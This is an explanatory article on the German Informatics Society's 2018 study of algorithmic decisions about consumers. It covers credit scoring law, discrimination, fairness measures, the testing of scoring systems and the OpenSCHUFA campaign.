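# The German Informatics Society's 2018 study on algorithmic decisions about consumers

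## Who commissioned the study, who wrote it and what it examined

*Technische und rechtliche Betrachtungen algorithmischer Entscheidungsverfahren* ("Technical and legal considerations of algorithmic decision-making procedures") is a German study from October 2018 on decisions about consumers that software makes or helps to make. A group of lawyers and computer scientists from the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German Informatics Society, wrote it for the government's advisory council on consumer affairs. They called for mandatory testing and certification of such software, a public "digital agency" with technical expertise, and more research combining law and computer science.

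### The commission and the authors

The Sachverständigenrat für Verbraucherfragen (SVRV), a council that advised the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, commissioned the study. *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* (2018), the SVRV's own report from the same month, lists nine council members. Seven were professors, in fields from commercial law to design research. The other two were an executive of the supermarket group REWE and a manager of North Rhine-Westphalia's consumer advice centre. None held a chair in computer science, which is probably one reason the council sought outside help.

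In its 2016 report *Verbraucherrecht 2.0*, the council had argued that the scoring clause in German data protection law could be a starting point for regulating self-learning algorithms more broadly. The new study took up that idea. The English text on the Gesellschaft für Informatik's project page, *Verbraucher-Scoring in der digitalen Welt*, gives the study's subject as "Consumer Scoring: Feasibility Study for an Algorithm Law". The study was timely, since the parties that formed the federal government in 2018 had included aims for regulating algorithmic decisions in their coalition agreement.

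Seven people wrote the study: Georg Borges, Matthias Grabmair, Daniel Krupka, Burkhard Schäfer, Erich Schweighofer, Christoph Sorge and Bernhard Waltl. The council lists all seven under GI's *Fachgruppe Rechtsinformatik*, its group for legal informatics, which covers the law of computing and the use of computers in law. Schweighofer, of the University of Vienna, was the group's spokesperson, and Krupka was GI's managing director. The minister, Katarina Barley, received the study at an event on recommendations for fair consumer scoring.

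The study is easily confused with the council's own report, *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* ("Scoring that does justice to consumers"). That report had its own lead authors, the council members Gerd Gigerenzer and Gert G. Wagner, and its own evidence. The council sent questionnaires to credit bureaus, car insurers and health insurers, and 75 of them took part. For the council, the research institute infas also interviewed 2,215 people by telephone about what they knew of scoring and what they would accept. The council used the GI study mainly in the legal chapter, where it calls the study a supporting element of its proposals for regulating scores. Elsewhere it cites GI on points including a right to carry out tests and the need for research on scoring and fundamental rights.

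The eight recommendations at the front of that report are therefore the council's, and one cannot assume that the GI study made them too. Agreement between the two documents also does not show which group persuaded the other. The council had already proposed a digital agency in 2016, two years before the GI group recommended one. This account of the study is based on GI's project page, DMEXCO's *AI* (an article published by a digital-marketing trade fair), and works that cite the study, chiefly the council's report.

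### Decisions, scores and prices

In the study, algorithmic decision-making (ADM) means procedures in which software makes a decision about a person or prepares one, often for a human to approve. An expert report published by vzbv (2019), the federation of German consumer organisations, similarly covered both systems that help people judge or categorise consumers and systems that decide fully automatically.

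Scoring is a narrower term, which the SVRV defines as assigning a number to a person in order to predict or steer their behaviour, usually with a computer program and a broad base of data. School marks would nearly meet this definition, and the council treats them as a forerunner of scoring.

The credit score is the familiar case. A credit bureau collects a person's borrowing history, records of missed payments and some personal details. Some bureaus add data about the neighbourhood. From these it works out how likely the person is to repay. The usual method in 2018 was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique; bureaus had tried neural networks but did not run them in daily business. The council gives a deliberately simple example with three inputs: the number of current accounts a person holds (x₁), the size of the person's existing loans (x₂) and the person's address (x₃),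 turned into a figure. The probability of default is then

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The statistician estimates the weights b from past borrowers' records and drops any input whose influence on default is not statistically significant. The formula gives a default risk of about 5 per cent when the weighted sum z is −3 and about 27 per cent when it is −1.

To turn that number into a decision, somebody has to choose the risk at which the answer changes from yes to no. A loan officer in a bank may consider the score alongside other documents, while an online shop's software compares it with a cut-off within seconds and either offers the customer payment on invoice or withholds it. Both can use the same calculation, but only the shop has automated the whole decision.

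A telematics tariff in car insurance is based on current driving behaviour. A smartphone app records how, when and where the policyholder drives, and the insurer or its contractor turns the record into a score for safe driving. Drivers who score above a set threshold get a discount. In 2018 German insurers offered this only as an addition to a conventionally calculated premium. The score is used for prediction, but it can also influence behaviour, because drivers can watch it and change their habits to raise it. They may misread it as a measure of driving skill, since an insurer can include the share of night driving or city driving, both of which raise the risk of an accident but have little to do with how well someone handles a car.

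In dynamic pricing, software resets prices as conditions in an online shop change. DMEXCO names it alongside credit scoring as a typical use of ADM. The council describes a version aimed at individuals, in which the shop reads a visitor's device and browsing history and tries to charge as much as that visitor is willing to pay. A shop can do this without giving the visitor a score, and the price is a number attached to the offer rather than the person, so a law written only for scores would not cover it. This is a practical reason to study ADM as a whole.

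### The scope and the two problem scenarios

The GI group examined only decisions relevant to consumers, which it defined as decisions that affect the legal relationships of natural persons in their capacity as consumers. The project page of the Gesellschaft für Informatik lists lending, job offers and insurance premiums. Job offers seem out of place, since an applicant is not buying anything. The council classed the scoring of job applicants as not directly relevant to consumers and left it out of its own report. That report covered only credit, car insurance and health, and left out personalised prices even though the council considered them a consumer matter. This suggests that the GI study had the wider scope.

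Within that field, the group announced two problem scenarios, which would be developed in the first part of the study and used in the rest of the analysis. One was discrimination, meaning an algorithm's use of inadmissible decision criteria. The project page mentions religious affiliation and sexual orientation in personnel decisions. The legal task is to establish which criteria the law prohibits, and the technical task is to find out how such criteria get into a program. A programmer may have entered them explicitly, or the program may use a seemingly harmless input that correlates with them.

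The other scenario concerned the conditions under which a machine's decision can be called substantively "correct" and how to ensure that it is. A decision can be wrong even if it uses no forbidden criterion. For example, a credit bureau that mixes up two people and assigns one of them the other's debts produces a bad score without discriminating against anyone. The council devotes part of its recommendations to this kind of mix-up.

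Krupka told DMEXCO that lawyers and computer scientists define "error" differently, and that the group first had to agree on common terminology. The difference is central to the second scenario. A program can follow its specification exactly and still refuse a loan unlawfully, or it can contain a bug that never changes an outcome. Any rule that requires a company to prevent "errors" has to specify which of these it covers.

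The study also compared legal systems. According to Krupka, the group left Asia out for lack of transparency, and all the other countries were already working on the subject, at different speeds. Some of them were hard to compare because their legal systems differ too much. The comparison therefore excluded China, whose planned social credit system dominated public debate about scoring at the time. The council did examine the Chinese pilot projects in its own report.

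For Krupka, a central issue was whether ADM needs special regulation at all in many cases, since much law already exists and may only need adapting in places. Schweighofer stressed instead that legal regulation was important but still at an early stage, partly because nobody yet had a full picture of the risks and partly because lawyers still had decisive questions to answer. The two positions are compatible, but they would lead a legislator to take different first steps.

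### The data protection law of 2018

Germany had no statute specifically on scoring, but its data protection law applied and had just changed. Domurath and Neubeck (2018) explain in *Verbraucher-Scoring aus Sicht des Datenschutzrechts*, a working paper for the council, that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a new version of the German Federal Data Protection Act (*Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, BDSG) took effect on 25 May 2018. The GI study appeared five months later. Three provisions matter most for scoring.

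Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a statute permits it, or the person has expressly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person demand that a human step in, state their point of view and contest the outcome. Such decisions may use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, only under further conditions.

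Whether Article 22 applies to scoring depends on what counts as a "decision", and the SVRV cites the GI study for the view that this is far from evident. It is unclear whether a credit bureau decides something when it calculates a score, or whether only the bank does. The usual legal view in 2018 was that Article 22 does not apply where a human has the last word. The SVRV considered that too crude and proposed looking at how an organisation really works. If employees can see the data behind a score and sometimes overrule it, the score resembles a second opinion and Article 22 does not apply. If the score stays attached to the person and nobody reviews it, or if an employee who departs from it runs a serious liability risk, the decision is automated in substance, even when a human signs the letter. By this test, Article 22 would cover scoring often, though not always.

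Under Article 15(1)(h), a person may ask a company whether it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 describes. If it does, the company must provide meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and intended effects of the processing for that person. It is unclear what "the logic involved" means, and the council remarks that mathematicians and computer scientists have no clearer idea than lawyers do. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the head of the regulation, add that the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but that companies must not use trade secrets as a reason to refuse all information.

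In 2014, ruling on a claim against SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, the Federal Court of Justice held under the older German law that SCHUFA had to tell people which kinds of data about them went into their score but could keep the weights (the b's in the formula above) secret. When the GI group was writing, commentators disagreed about whether the GDPR now required more.

Section 31 of the BDSG is the German scoring clause, and unlike the two European articles it addresses the quality of the calculation. It applies when a company uses a probability value about someone's future behaviour to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The company must meet four conditions:

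- It has complied with data protection law in general.
- The data are demonstrably relevant to the probability in question, on the basis of a scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical method.
- The calculation does not use address data alone.
- If it uses address data at all, the company has told the person beforehand and documented having done so.

Scores from credit bureaus are subject to extra rules on unpaid debts. A missed payment may count only if, for instance, there is a court judgment, the debtor has acknowledged the debt, or the debtor has raised no objection and has received at least two written reminders and a warning that a bureau may take the debt into account.

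Section 31 was plainly written for credit scores, and the council reads it as excluding driving or health scores that express no probability. Most telematics tariffs would fall outside it, as would dynamic prices that don't forecast the customer's behaviour. Some lawyers doubted that Germany was entitled to add such a clause to the GDPR. The council also points out that the standard is low even for credit scores, because any method that predicts better than a coin toss can be statistically sound. A lender could therefore meet the clause's scientific requirement with a score that is wrong about a great many people.

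## Deciding when an automated decision is wrong or discriminatory

### Four kinds of fault

A decision about a consumer can go wrong in at least four ways, which underlie the disagreement over the word "error" that Krupka described. Someone may have supplied wrong data, the program may depart from its specification, the prediction may prove false, or the law may forbid the decision even if the data, program and prediction are sound. Schweighofer conflated some of these when telling DMEXCO that ADM systems need checking for "errors, especially discrimination".

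Wrong data can enter at several points. The SVRV describes drivers on telematics tariffs who lost points for speeding because an outdated map still showed the lower limit for roadworks that had ended. Credit bureaus also find it harder to match records to immigrants whose names have been transcribed into the Latin alphabet. Even a correct score can be assigned to the wrong person if the bank or shop that requested it mixes up its own sources. Nobody knows how often these errors happen. The SVRV compared the roughly 1,000 questions, comments and complaints that SCHUFA receives each day with the roughly 400,000 requests from its business customers, which gives 0.25 per cent. It called this the minimum error rate because many people never notice a mistake, but the true rate could be lower, as some of the 1,000 were presumably only asking a question.

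Programmers usually call a departure from the specification a bug. In *Mehr Teilhabe am Kreditmarkt ermöglichen*, a study of wrongly refused credit, Roggemann, Damar-Blanken and colleagues (2024) relay a lawyer's account of banks whose systems had sent credit bureaus missed-payment reports that they should never have sent. This is a software fault at the bank, but it is wrong data at the bureau, whose own program may be working perfectly.

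A prediction can be wrong even when the data are correct and the program works as its designers intended. *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* (Kolleck and Orwat 2020), a paper for the German parliament's technology assessment office, describes a hospital system that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with several chronic illnesses than for patients who had only pneumonia. The chronically ill patients in its training data had survived because doctors had treated them intensively, but the system had no usable information about that treatment.

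A single default does not show that a credit score was wrong. If 100 borrowers each have a default risk of 5 per cent and five of them default, the score was right about the group. A decision can be wrong about a person only when the lender turns the risk into a yes or no, and either grants a loan that goes bad or refuses someone who would have paid. Roggemann and colleagues call the wrongful refusal a "false negative" because the applicant gets a negative answer, while the council calls it a "false positive" because the score raised a false alarm about default.

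### Direct and indirect discrimination

The General Equal Treatment Act (*Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz*, AGG) of 2006 largely determines whether the law forbids a decision. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), a bill to amend the act, explains that it implemented four European directives and covers employment and civil law. Section 1 protects race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity, but not income or place of residence.

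Under section 3, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of such a characteristic. Kolleck and Orwat describe an unusually clear case from Austria, where the employment service's formula for rating jobseekers was public. Being a woman lowered the rating, and having care duties lowered it further, but only for women. Kolleck and Orwat still hesitate to call the system discriminatory, because the service gave most support to the middle of its three groups, so a lower rating could bring a woman more help.

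Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral criterion puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the criterion and the means are appropriate and necessary. The SVRV considers indirect discrimination the greater danger in scoring because so many seemingly harmless inputs can act as proxies for protected characteristics. Height, shopping habits or hobbies can indicate sex, and a small number of Facebook "likes" can reveal ethnic origin or sexual orientation with some probability. Bureaus have also reportedly guessed people's ages from their first names.

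Removing every input that correlates with a protected characteristic would leave few inputs, so the council considers whether each use is justified. It would let a car insurer penalise risky driving even if most risky drivers are men, since men can drive more carefully. It objects to using ethnic origin to predict default, even if the prediction is accurate, because if earlier discrimination has left a group poorer, a lender who relies on the correlation helps keep it poor. Address data raise a similar concern. Someone whose score is bad because their neighbours don't pay their debts can improve it only by moving, and the worse loan terms may themselves make default more likely.

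These examples come from the council, which defines discrimination more broadly than the GI group, whose term is "inadmissible criteria". The council includes unequal treatment by any criterion that needs special justification, and it stresses that such treatment can be lawful.

Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss a disadvantage that comes from a combination of characteristics. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and refuses 20 from immigrant women, 10 from immigrant men, 10 from other women and 20 from other men. The refusal rate is then 15 per cent for women, men, immigrants and non-immigrants alike, yet immigrant women are refused twice as often as immigrant men. The council notes that the European Court of Justice declined in the 2016 *Parris* case to recognise a combination of characteristics as a separate ground of discrimination.

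### An example with two groups

In a second invented case, a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 100 applicants would default and 900 would pay. The lender decides using a score that contains no protected characteristic. It refuses 80 of the 100 applicants who would default in each group, but also 90 who would pay in group A and 270 in group B.

The lender can truthfully advertise a score that is right 80 per cent of the time, but that figure is an average of 89 per cent for group A and 71 per cent for group B. If 9,000 applicants came from group A and 1,000 from group B, overall accuracy would rise to 87 per cent with no change in either group's error rates. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because a lender who accepted everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time.

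The council lists several ways to compare the groups, including the five measures in the table, and cites the GI study in that discussion.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Share of correct decisions | 89% | 71% |
| Statistical parity | Share of applicants refused | 17% | 35% |
| Conditional procedure accuracy | Share of defaulters refused | 80% | 80% |
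| | Share of good payers refused | 10% | 30% |
| Conditional use accuracy | Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 47% | 23% |
| | Share of accepted applicants who pay | 98% | 97% |
| Treatment equality | Missed defaulters per good payer refused | 0.22 | 0.07 |

A good payer in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A, but this does not settle whether the refusals are illegal discrimination. If the groups are users of two brands of phone, the AGG does not apply. If they differ in ethnic origin or sex, it applies only if it also covers the contract. Its general ban on discrimination in civil law covers private insurance and mass transactions, which a business typically concludes on comparable terms without regard to the person. A loan that depends on an individual credit check fits that description poorly, though the AGG covers more types of contract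 when the discrimination is based on race or ethnic origin.

If the Act does apply, the absence of a protected characteristic from the inputs is evidence against direct discrimination, but indirect discrimination is still possible. The Act sets no percentage at which a difference becomes a "particular disadvantage". The lender may also try to justify the difference, and avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim. But since both groups default at the same rate, the lender cannot say that group B is the worse risk. It might argue instead that it has too little information about group B, perhaps because many people in the group arrived in the country recently. A court would then have to decide whether the lender could have obtained better data or used another score at reasonable cost.

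### When fairness criteria conflict

Because the two groups default equally often, nothing in mathematics prevents a lender from treating them equally by all five measures. This changes when default rates differ. Let p be a group's default rate, t the share of its defaulters whom the lender refuses, and f the share of its good payers whom the lender refuses. Then

odds that a refused applicant would have defaulted = p/(1 − p) × t/f

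If t and f are the same for two groups but p differs, the odds must differ too. A lender that refuses good payers at the same rate in both groups, and defaulters at the same rate in both, will therefore be right more often when it refuses people in one group than in the other, unless it never refuses a good payer.

The SVRV illustrates this with 10,000 low earners, of whom 5 per cent would default, and 10,000 high earners, of whom 0.5 per cent would. The score correctly classifies 90 per cent of defaulters and 90 per cent of good payers in both groups. It flags 450 defaulters and 950 good payers among the low earners, so 32 per cent of those warnings are correct. It flags 45 defaulters and 995 good payers among the high earners, so only 4 per cent of those warnings are correct. (The council prints 955 instead of 995, which hardly alters the result.) To make the two shares roughly equal, the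 score would have to classify 99 per cent of the high earners correctly.

The council refers readers to the GI study for similar calculations. It also follows the study in using Berk and colleagues' (2017) term "total fairness" for meeting all five criteria at once, and concludes that very probably no method will ever achieve this. That is too cautious for the two criteria in the equation, because it is algebraically impossible to meet both whenever default rates differ and the score makes mistakes of this kind.

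The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk rating, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Defenders of the software replied that people with the same score reoffended equally often, regardless of race. Both claims can be true, but the measures behind them are easy to confuse. Kolleck and Orwat report ProPublica's figures as the shares of black and white people in the high-risk group who did not reoffend, rather than the shares of non-reoffenders who were rated higher-risk.

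Two further points in the council's discussion come from the GI study. First, a developer who removes inputs because they correlate with a protected characteristic usually makes the score less accurate, so more people get a wrong score. Second, skewed training data can make a characteristic look decisive. In the example, three-quarters of the people recorded as creditworthy are women, and the software infers that sex matters most. The council's retelling omits the share of women among the people recorded as not creditworthy. If that share is also three-quarters, women and men are creditworthy at the same rate, so sex doesn't predict creditworthiness.

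Mathematics cannot tell a lender which measure to prefer. The council wants society to debate the matter and parliament, if necessary, to decide it.

### How many refusals are wrongful

Unlike in the invented example, a real lender cannot know which refusals were mistakes, because someone who never gets a loan never has the chance to repay it. Roggemann and colleagues, at the Hamburg institut für finanzdienstleistungen (iff), therefore had to rely on estimates from expert interviews and a commissioned telephone survey of 50 banks and 50 online retailers. On average, the banks estimated that 6.6 per cent of their refusals were unjustified, with answers ranging from 0 to 20 per cent. In the expert interviews, a financial services provider guessed 10 to 30 per cent and a credit bureau 0.01 per cent. iff's press release *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten*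 (2024) attributes an estimate of "about 6 per cent" to banks and retailers together, but the figure in the study comes from the banks alone.

The estimate may well be too low. In a population like the invented one, where a tenth of applicants would default and the lender catches 80 per cent of them, the lender would have to refuse fewer than one good payer in a hundred for only 6.6 per cent of refusals to be wrongful. Few scores are likely to be that accurate, although banks also refuse people on simpler grounds, such as a current insolvency. The bankers may instead have understood the question differently. The researchers define an unjustified refusal as one where the applicant would have paid, but the bankers were asked only for the share of "unjustified" refusals, which they could have taken to mean refusals based on wrong data. Banks also have little reason to look for good payers they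 turned away. In the survey, 56 per cent said they would rather risk an unjustified refusal than an incautious approval.

SCHUFA paid for the study and sat on its steering group, alongside lenders, academics and consumer advocates. It also supplied the figures on its own mistakes. According to the iff, 31 per cent of the individual queries SCHUFA handled in 2023 concerned entries about missed payments, and 15 per cent of these complaints were justified, meaning that SCHUFA corrected its data.

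The study has more evidence on who is at risk than on how many people are. Young people and recent immigrants often have too short a credit history for a reliable prediction. In a separate survey, 28 per cent of applicants aged 16 to 24 had been refused, the highest share of any age group. Young applicants were still more likely to be refused after the researchers controlled for financial situation, employment, financial literacy and nationality. This deserves attention because age is a protected characteristic. However, the researchers go too far when they describe the result as showing more *unjustified* refusals, because the survey did not record whether the young applicants would have paid.

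### Giving consumers the means to prove it

A person refused credit sees only their own decision and cannot tell whether the lender treats a whole group worse. In 2018, the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) proposed that consumers should be able to learn how scores are distributed across groups with different protected characteristics, where the provider can determine this. The proposal would build on the right to information under the GDPR. Such figures could matter in court, since Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) eases the burden of proof for claimants under certain conditions.

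In the two-group example, disclosure would show that the lender refuses 17 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other. It would not show the more telling comparison, which is that the lender refuses 10 per cent of good payers in the first group and 30 per cent in the second. Data protection is also a difficulty, because a bureau that does not know anyone's ethnic origin cannot report scores by ethnic origin, and few people would want it to start collecting that information.

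The council also proposed that associations should be able to sue over discrimination in scoring. Individual consumers rarely sue, because the sums at stake are small and the company has more money, legal knowledge and experience of litigation.

The government's 2026 bill makes more modest changes. It would give people four months instead of two to bring a claim, according to a leaflet from the federal ministry for education and family affairs (BMBFSFJ, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes FAQ*, 2026). The civil rights organisation GFF (2026) welcomed plans for a conciliation body and a larger role for the federal anti-discrimination agency in court cases, but complained that the draft did not address systemic problems. In its comments, BAGSO, a federation of senior citizens' organisations, raised two larger changes: extending the AGG to all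 automated decision procedures and giving associations the right to sue.

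## Checking a system by disclosure, testing and audit

### Source code and explanations

To show that a decision was wrong or discriminatory, people first have to find out how the system reached it. An obvious demand is for the source code, a program's written instructions. Citing the GI study among other works, the SVRV argues that publishing the code of even a simple program would seldom help consumers, since most of them cannot read it. It argues that experts, too, need another form of transparency.

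The three-input credit score described earlier shows why. Its program could contain little more than the formula. An expert reading it would see that the address counts, but perhaps not how much, because the weights may well be in a separate file. Even with both the formula and the weights, the expert could not tell whose records the statistician used or how often the score is wrong. A neural network's code is even less informative, because it describes generic arithmetic. Everything specific to lending is in the many learned weights, which mean little individually.

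The council also refers readers to the GI study for explainable artificial intelligence, a field whose researchers look for ways to describe what a complicated model does. One way is to approximate the model with a regression equation or a decision tree, which is a sequence of simple questions. The researcher feeds many cases to the model, records its answers and fits the tree to them. A tree that reproduces 95 of every 100 answers is a useful summary, but its answer may differ from the model's for the applicant who asked for an explanation.

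A lender could instead use a simple model from the start. Francesca Rossi of IBM, whom the council quotes, presented this as a choice between accuracy and traceability. The council doubts that credit scoring involves much of a trade-off. It cites the statistician David Hand, who disputes that one exists, and research suggesting that data quality matters more than the sophistication of the method.

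Disclosure is most useful for finding errors in a person's own record. Often only that person knows that a debt belongs to somebody else, and people cannot use the GDPR's right to correction if they do not know what a bureau has stored about them. They also have to understand what they receive. In an earlier representative survey that the council cites, almost half of respondents found the bureaus' explanations inadequate and often incomprehensible. The council therefore wants someone to test explanations on consumers instead of relying on experts' assurances.

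### Trade secrets and gaming

SCHUFA keeps its formula secret so that competitors can't copy it and consumers can't manipulate their scores, according to *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in the banking trade magazine *bank und markt*.

In its 2014 ruling, the Federal Court of Justice accepted the commercial reason and let SCHUFA withhold the weights, treating the scoring method as a constitutionally protected trade secret. The council found more than a dozen legal commentaries on the ruling, ranging from emphatic approval to criticism. Opposition members of parliament proposed a law that would have required bureaus to disclose the weights, the individual data and the comparison groups they used, but the bill failed. The claimant took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which had not decided it by October 2018. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports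 that the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's explanations back to Dresden in October 2026. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026).

Manipulation, or "gaming", means changing an input without changing the risk it is supposed to indicate. If a score penalises people for having many current accounts, someone with five could close three and look safer without becoming more likely to repay. Google had this problem after publishing PageRank, its method for ranking web pages, in 1998. Krafft and Zweig (2018) recount in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* that website owners began to buy links, set up networks of pages that linked to one another and hide popular search terms in their pages.

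According to the council, a provider can respond to gaming either by keeping its method secret or by dropping inputs that merely correlate with the risk and keeping those that cause it. Someone who pays off a loan to improve their score does have less debt to service, so telling people that this helps does no harm. The council concedes that the second option is harder but considers it fairer. bank und markt attributes the argument about gaming to the court, but the wording comes from the council's report, which cites the ruling only for the provider's interest in secrecy.

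Keeping a score secret makes little sense if it is meant to change behaviour. Sparkassen DirektVersicherung told its telematics customers that acceleration and braking made up 40 per cent of the score, speeding 30 per cent, night driving 20 per cent and city driving 10 per cent. Drivers could act on this, but even complete disclosure of a formula does not show how good it is, and the council could not tell whether the weights matched each factor's actual influence on accidents.

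The council could not agree on how much consumers should learn. It jointly recommended that providers disclose the features that matter to consumers and, if possible, their weights, without violating trade secrets. Some members wanted providers to disclose every feature and its relative weight in all cases, even against their interest in secrecy, and to protect only how they developed and programmed the score. All members agreed that supervisory authorities should see everything.

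SCHUFA's later reform exposed a gap in both positions, because a consumer who understands one score may still not know about the score used to decide their application. In March 2026, SCHUFA announced a score that consumers were supposed to understand, with 12 criteria instead of about 100. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* then found that SCHUFA was also using other models, including a separate mortgage score.

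### A right to test and a duty to test

The GI group put more emphasis on testing and recommended a legal right to carry out tests. Schweighofer told DMEXCO that legislators should first create a framework that provides certainty about how to perform and evaluate tests, and that once suitable procedures exist, the law should require sufficient testing before a system goes into use.

The right would presumably help outsiders, while the duty would bind the companies that build or use the systems. Settling the framework first makes sense. Without agreed procedures, a company could satisfy the duty with a trivial test, and an outsider who sends a lender invented applications could breach the lender's terms of use or look like a fraudster.

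In a black-box test, the tester systematically varies the inputs and compares the outputs. The council likens this to how Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing foundation, judges a product by using it, without studying its blueprint or recipe.

Suppose a tester invents 500 loan applicants and applies twice for each, first with a postcode in district A and then with one in district B, changing nothing else. The tester uses the same two postcodes throughout. The lender makes the same decision both times for 440 applicants. For 55 of the other 60, it accepts the application from district A and refuses the one from district B.

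If the postcode had no effect and the decisions differed only by chance, each difference would be as likely to favour B as A, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 55 to 5 would be about 1 in 100 billion. The postcode, or something the lender derives from it, such as the local rate of unpaid debts, therefore affects the decision. For these profiles, it raises the refusal rate in B by 10 percentage points, a net 50 refusals in 500.

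Under the logistic formula, a change of postcode alone can't explain the five reversals, because it adds a fixed amount to z and so could push decisions in only one direction. Either the lender uses a more complicated model, in which the effect of the postcode depends on other inputs, or something else changed between the two applications. Submitting some identical profiles twice would help the tester distinguish between these explanations.

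The lender may have used the postcode even in the 440 pairs where both versions got the same decision. Suppose it refuses anyone whose default risk exceeds 10 per cent, and living in B rather than A adds 0.4 to z. For an applicant with z = −3 in A, moving to B raises the risk from 5 to 7 per cent, and the lender accepts both versions. For an applicant with z = −2.4 in A, the move raises the risk from 8 to 12 per cent, and the lender refuses only the version in B. The number of changed decisions therefore depends on how many profiles the tester places near the cut-off, so the result of 60 in 500 does not estimate how many real customers the postcode harms.

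The test rules out a decision based on the postcode alone, since all 500 pairs would then have had the same outcome. But the lender may combine its own information with a bureau's score based entirely on the address, which section 31 of the BDSG forbids. A Hamburg court found in 2017 that the credit bureau Bürgel had calculated a customer's score in this way. A tester with access to the score itself could look for this practice by keeping the address fixed and varying everything else.

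The postcode can stand in for a protected characteristic, and so raise the issue of indirect discrimination, if the share of applicants with that characteristic differs between the two districts. If 40 per cent of applicants from B and 10 per cent of those from A belong to an ethnic minority, the penalty falls more heavily on that minority. If the shares are equal, the postcode does not lead to discrimination in this way. The tester has to get these figures from another source, because the invented applicants have no ethnic origin.

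The test also cannot establish whether the postcode predicts default, because invented applicants do not take out loans. People in B may default more often than otherwise similar people in A, or the lender may be rejecting good customers without reason. Only repayment records can show which is true.

### OpenSCHUFA

In February 2018 two non-profit organisations, the Open Knowledge Foundation and AlgorithmWatch, set out to reconstruct SCHUFA's formula from outside. Their campaign, OpenSCHUFA, asked people to request their SCHUFA data and donate them together with personal details. By the end of November the organisers had just under 3,000 data sets but had not worked out the formula.

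The organisers nevertheless declared the scoring procedure broken. Age and sex appeared to affect the scores, though the organisers could not say how. They also objected that SCHUFA scored people about whom it held only three pieces of economic information, including nearly 20 per cent of the donors.

The donors were volunteers who, the organisers admitted, came mainly from particular social milieus. bank und markt suspected that people with mediocre ratings were overrepresented but offered no evidence. This self-selection is a more serious problem than the sample's size. SCHUFA pointed out that the sample covered 0.0042 per cent of the 67.5 million people in its files, but a random sample of this size would give most percentages to within about two points.

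The magazine also defended the practices themselves. It argued that young men are over-indebted more often than other groups, so a higher risk estimate for them might be right, and that requiring 100 pieces of information before scoring anyone would shut young people out of credit. The second argument is good. The first is relevant only to whether age and sex predict default, and because both are protected characteristics, whether a lender may use them is a separate question.

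A similar project on Google's search engine got further. Before the 2017 federal election, more than 4,000 volunteers sent Krafft and Zweig their results for 16 political search terms. When the researchers compared any two volunteers' results for a politician's name, on average all but one or two links appeared in both, so Google was personalising these searches very little. The volunteers were no more representative than OpenSCHUFA's, but their results were comparable because they had all searched for the same terms at set times. OpenSCHUFA's donors differed in debts, accounts, age and address all at once. A right to test would have let the organisers change just one of these details and ask SCHUFA for a new score.

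### Error rates, audits and certificates

To check how well a score predicts, an examiner needs to know what happened to the people it rated. Developers can test the model before use by holding back some past cases and comparing its predictions with the known outcomes. Outsiders can also test it if they obtain the data. Krafft and Zweig examined COMPAS, American software that predicts reoffending, without its code, using scores and reoffending records that ProPublica had published.

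The manufacturer put the quality of COMPAS at 70 per cent, and the data confirmed this. The figure is the "area under the curve" (AUC). Out of all possible pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, it is the share in which the reoffender had the higher score. Yet only about half the people in the high-risk class reoffended, and for serious offences such as robbery only 20 per cent did.

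Krafft and Zweig explain the gap with an example of 100 people ranked by risk, of whom 10 reoffend. The reoffenders are in positions 4, 5, 19, 20, 21, 35, 36, 59, 60 and 66. Pairing each reoffender with each person who does not reoffend gives 900 pairs, and the ranking places the reoffender higher in 630 of them, or 70 per cent. But only two of the ten people ranked highest reoffend. A judge assessing one defendant at a time needs to know how many of the people ranked as high risk reoffend. A lender deciding which applicants to refuse needs the equivalent figure for defaults, because they are also rare.

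The council wants providers in sensitive fields to report such measures to the supervisory authorities. Its list includes the AUC, the false-positive rate, the hit rate and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one, so it would be 0.4 in this example. Providers would report the measures for everyone together and for subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age and education. In the earlier example of two groups of borrowers, this would show that good payers are refused more often in one group than in the other. The lender has no repayment records for people it refused, but a credit bureau can follow those who later borrow elsewhere.

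Providers were not publishing such figures in 2018. The council's market survey that spring covered both transparency and statistical quality, but it produced limited evidence on quality because 62 of the 75 participants were health insurers, whom the council exempted from most of the questions on calculation and statistical quality. The other participants were three of the five credit bureaus it had approached and the insurers behind ten telematics tariffs. The council promised anonymity to encourage frank answers and acknowledged that it could not always verify them.

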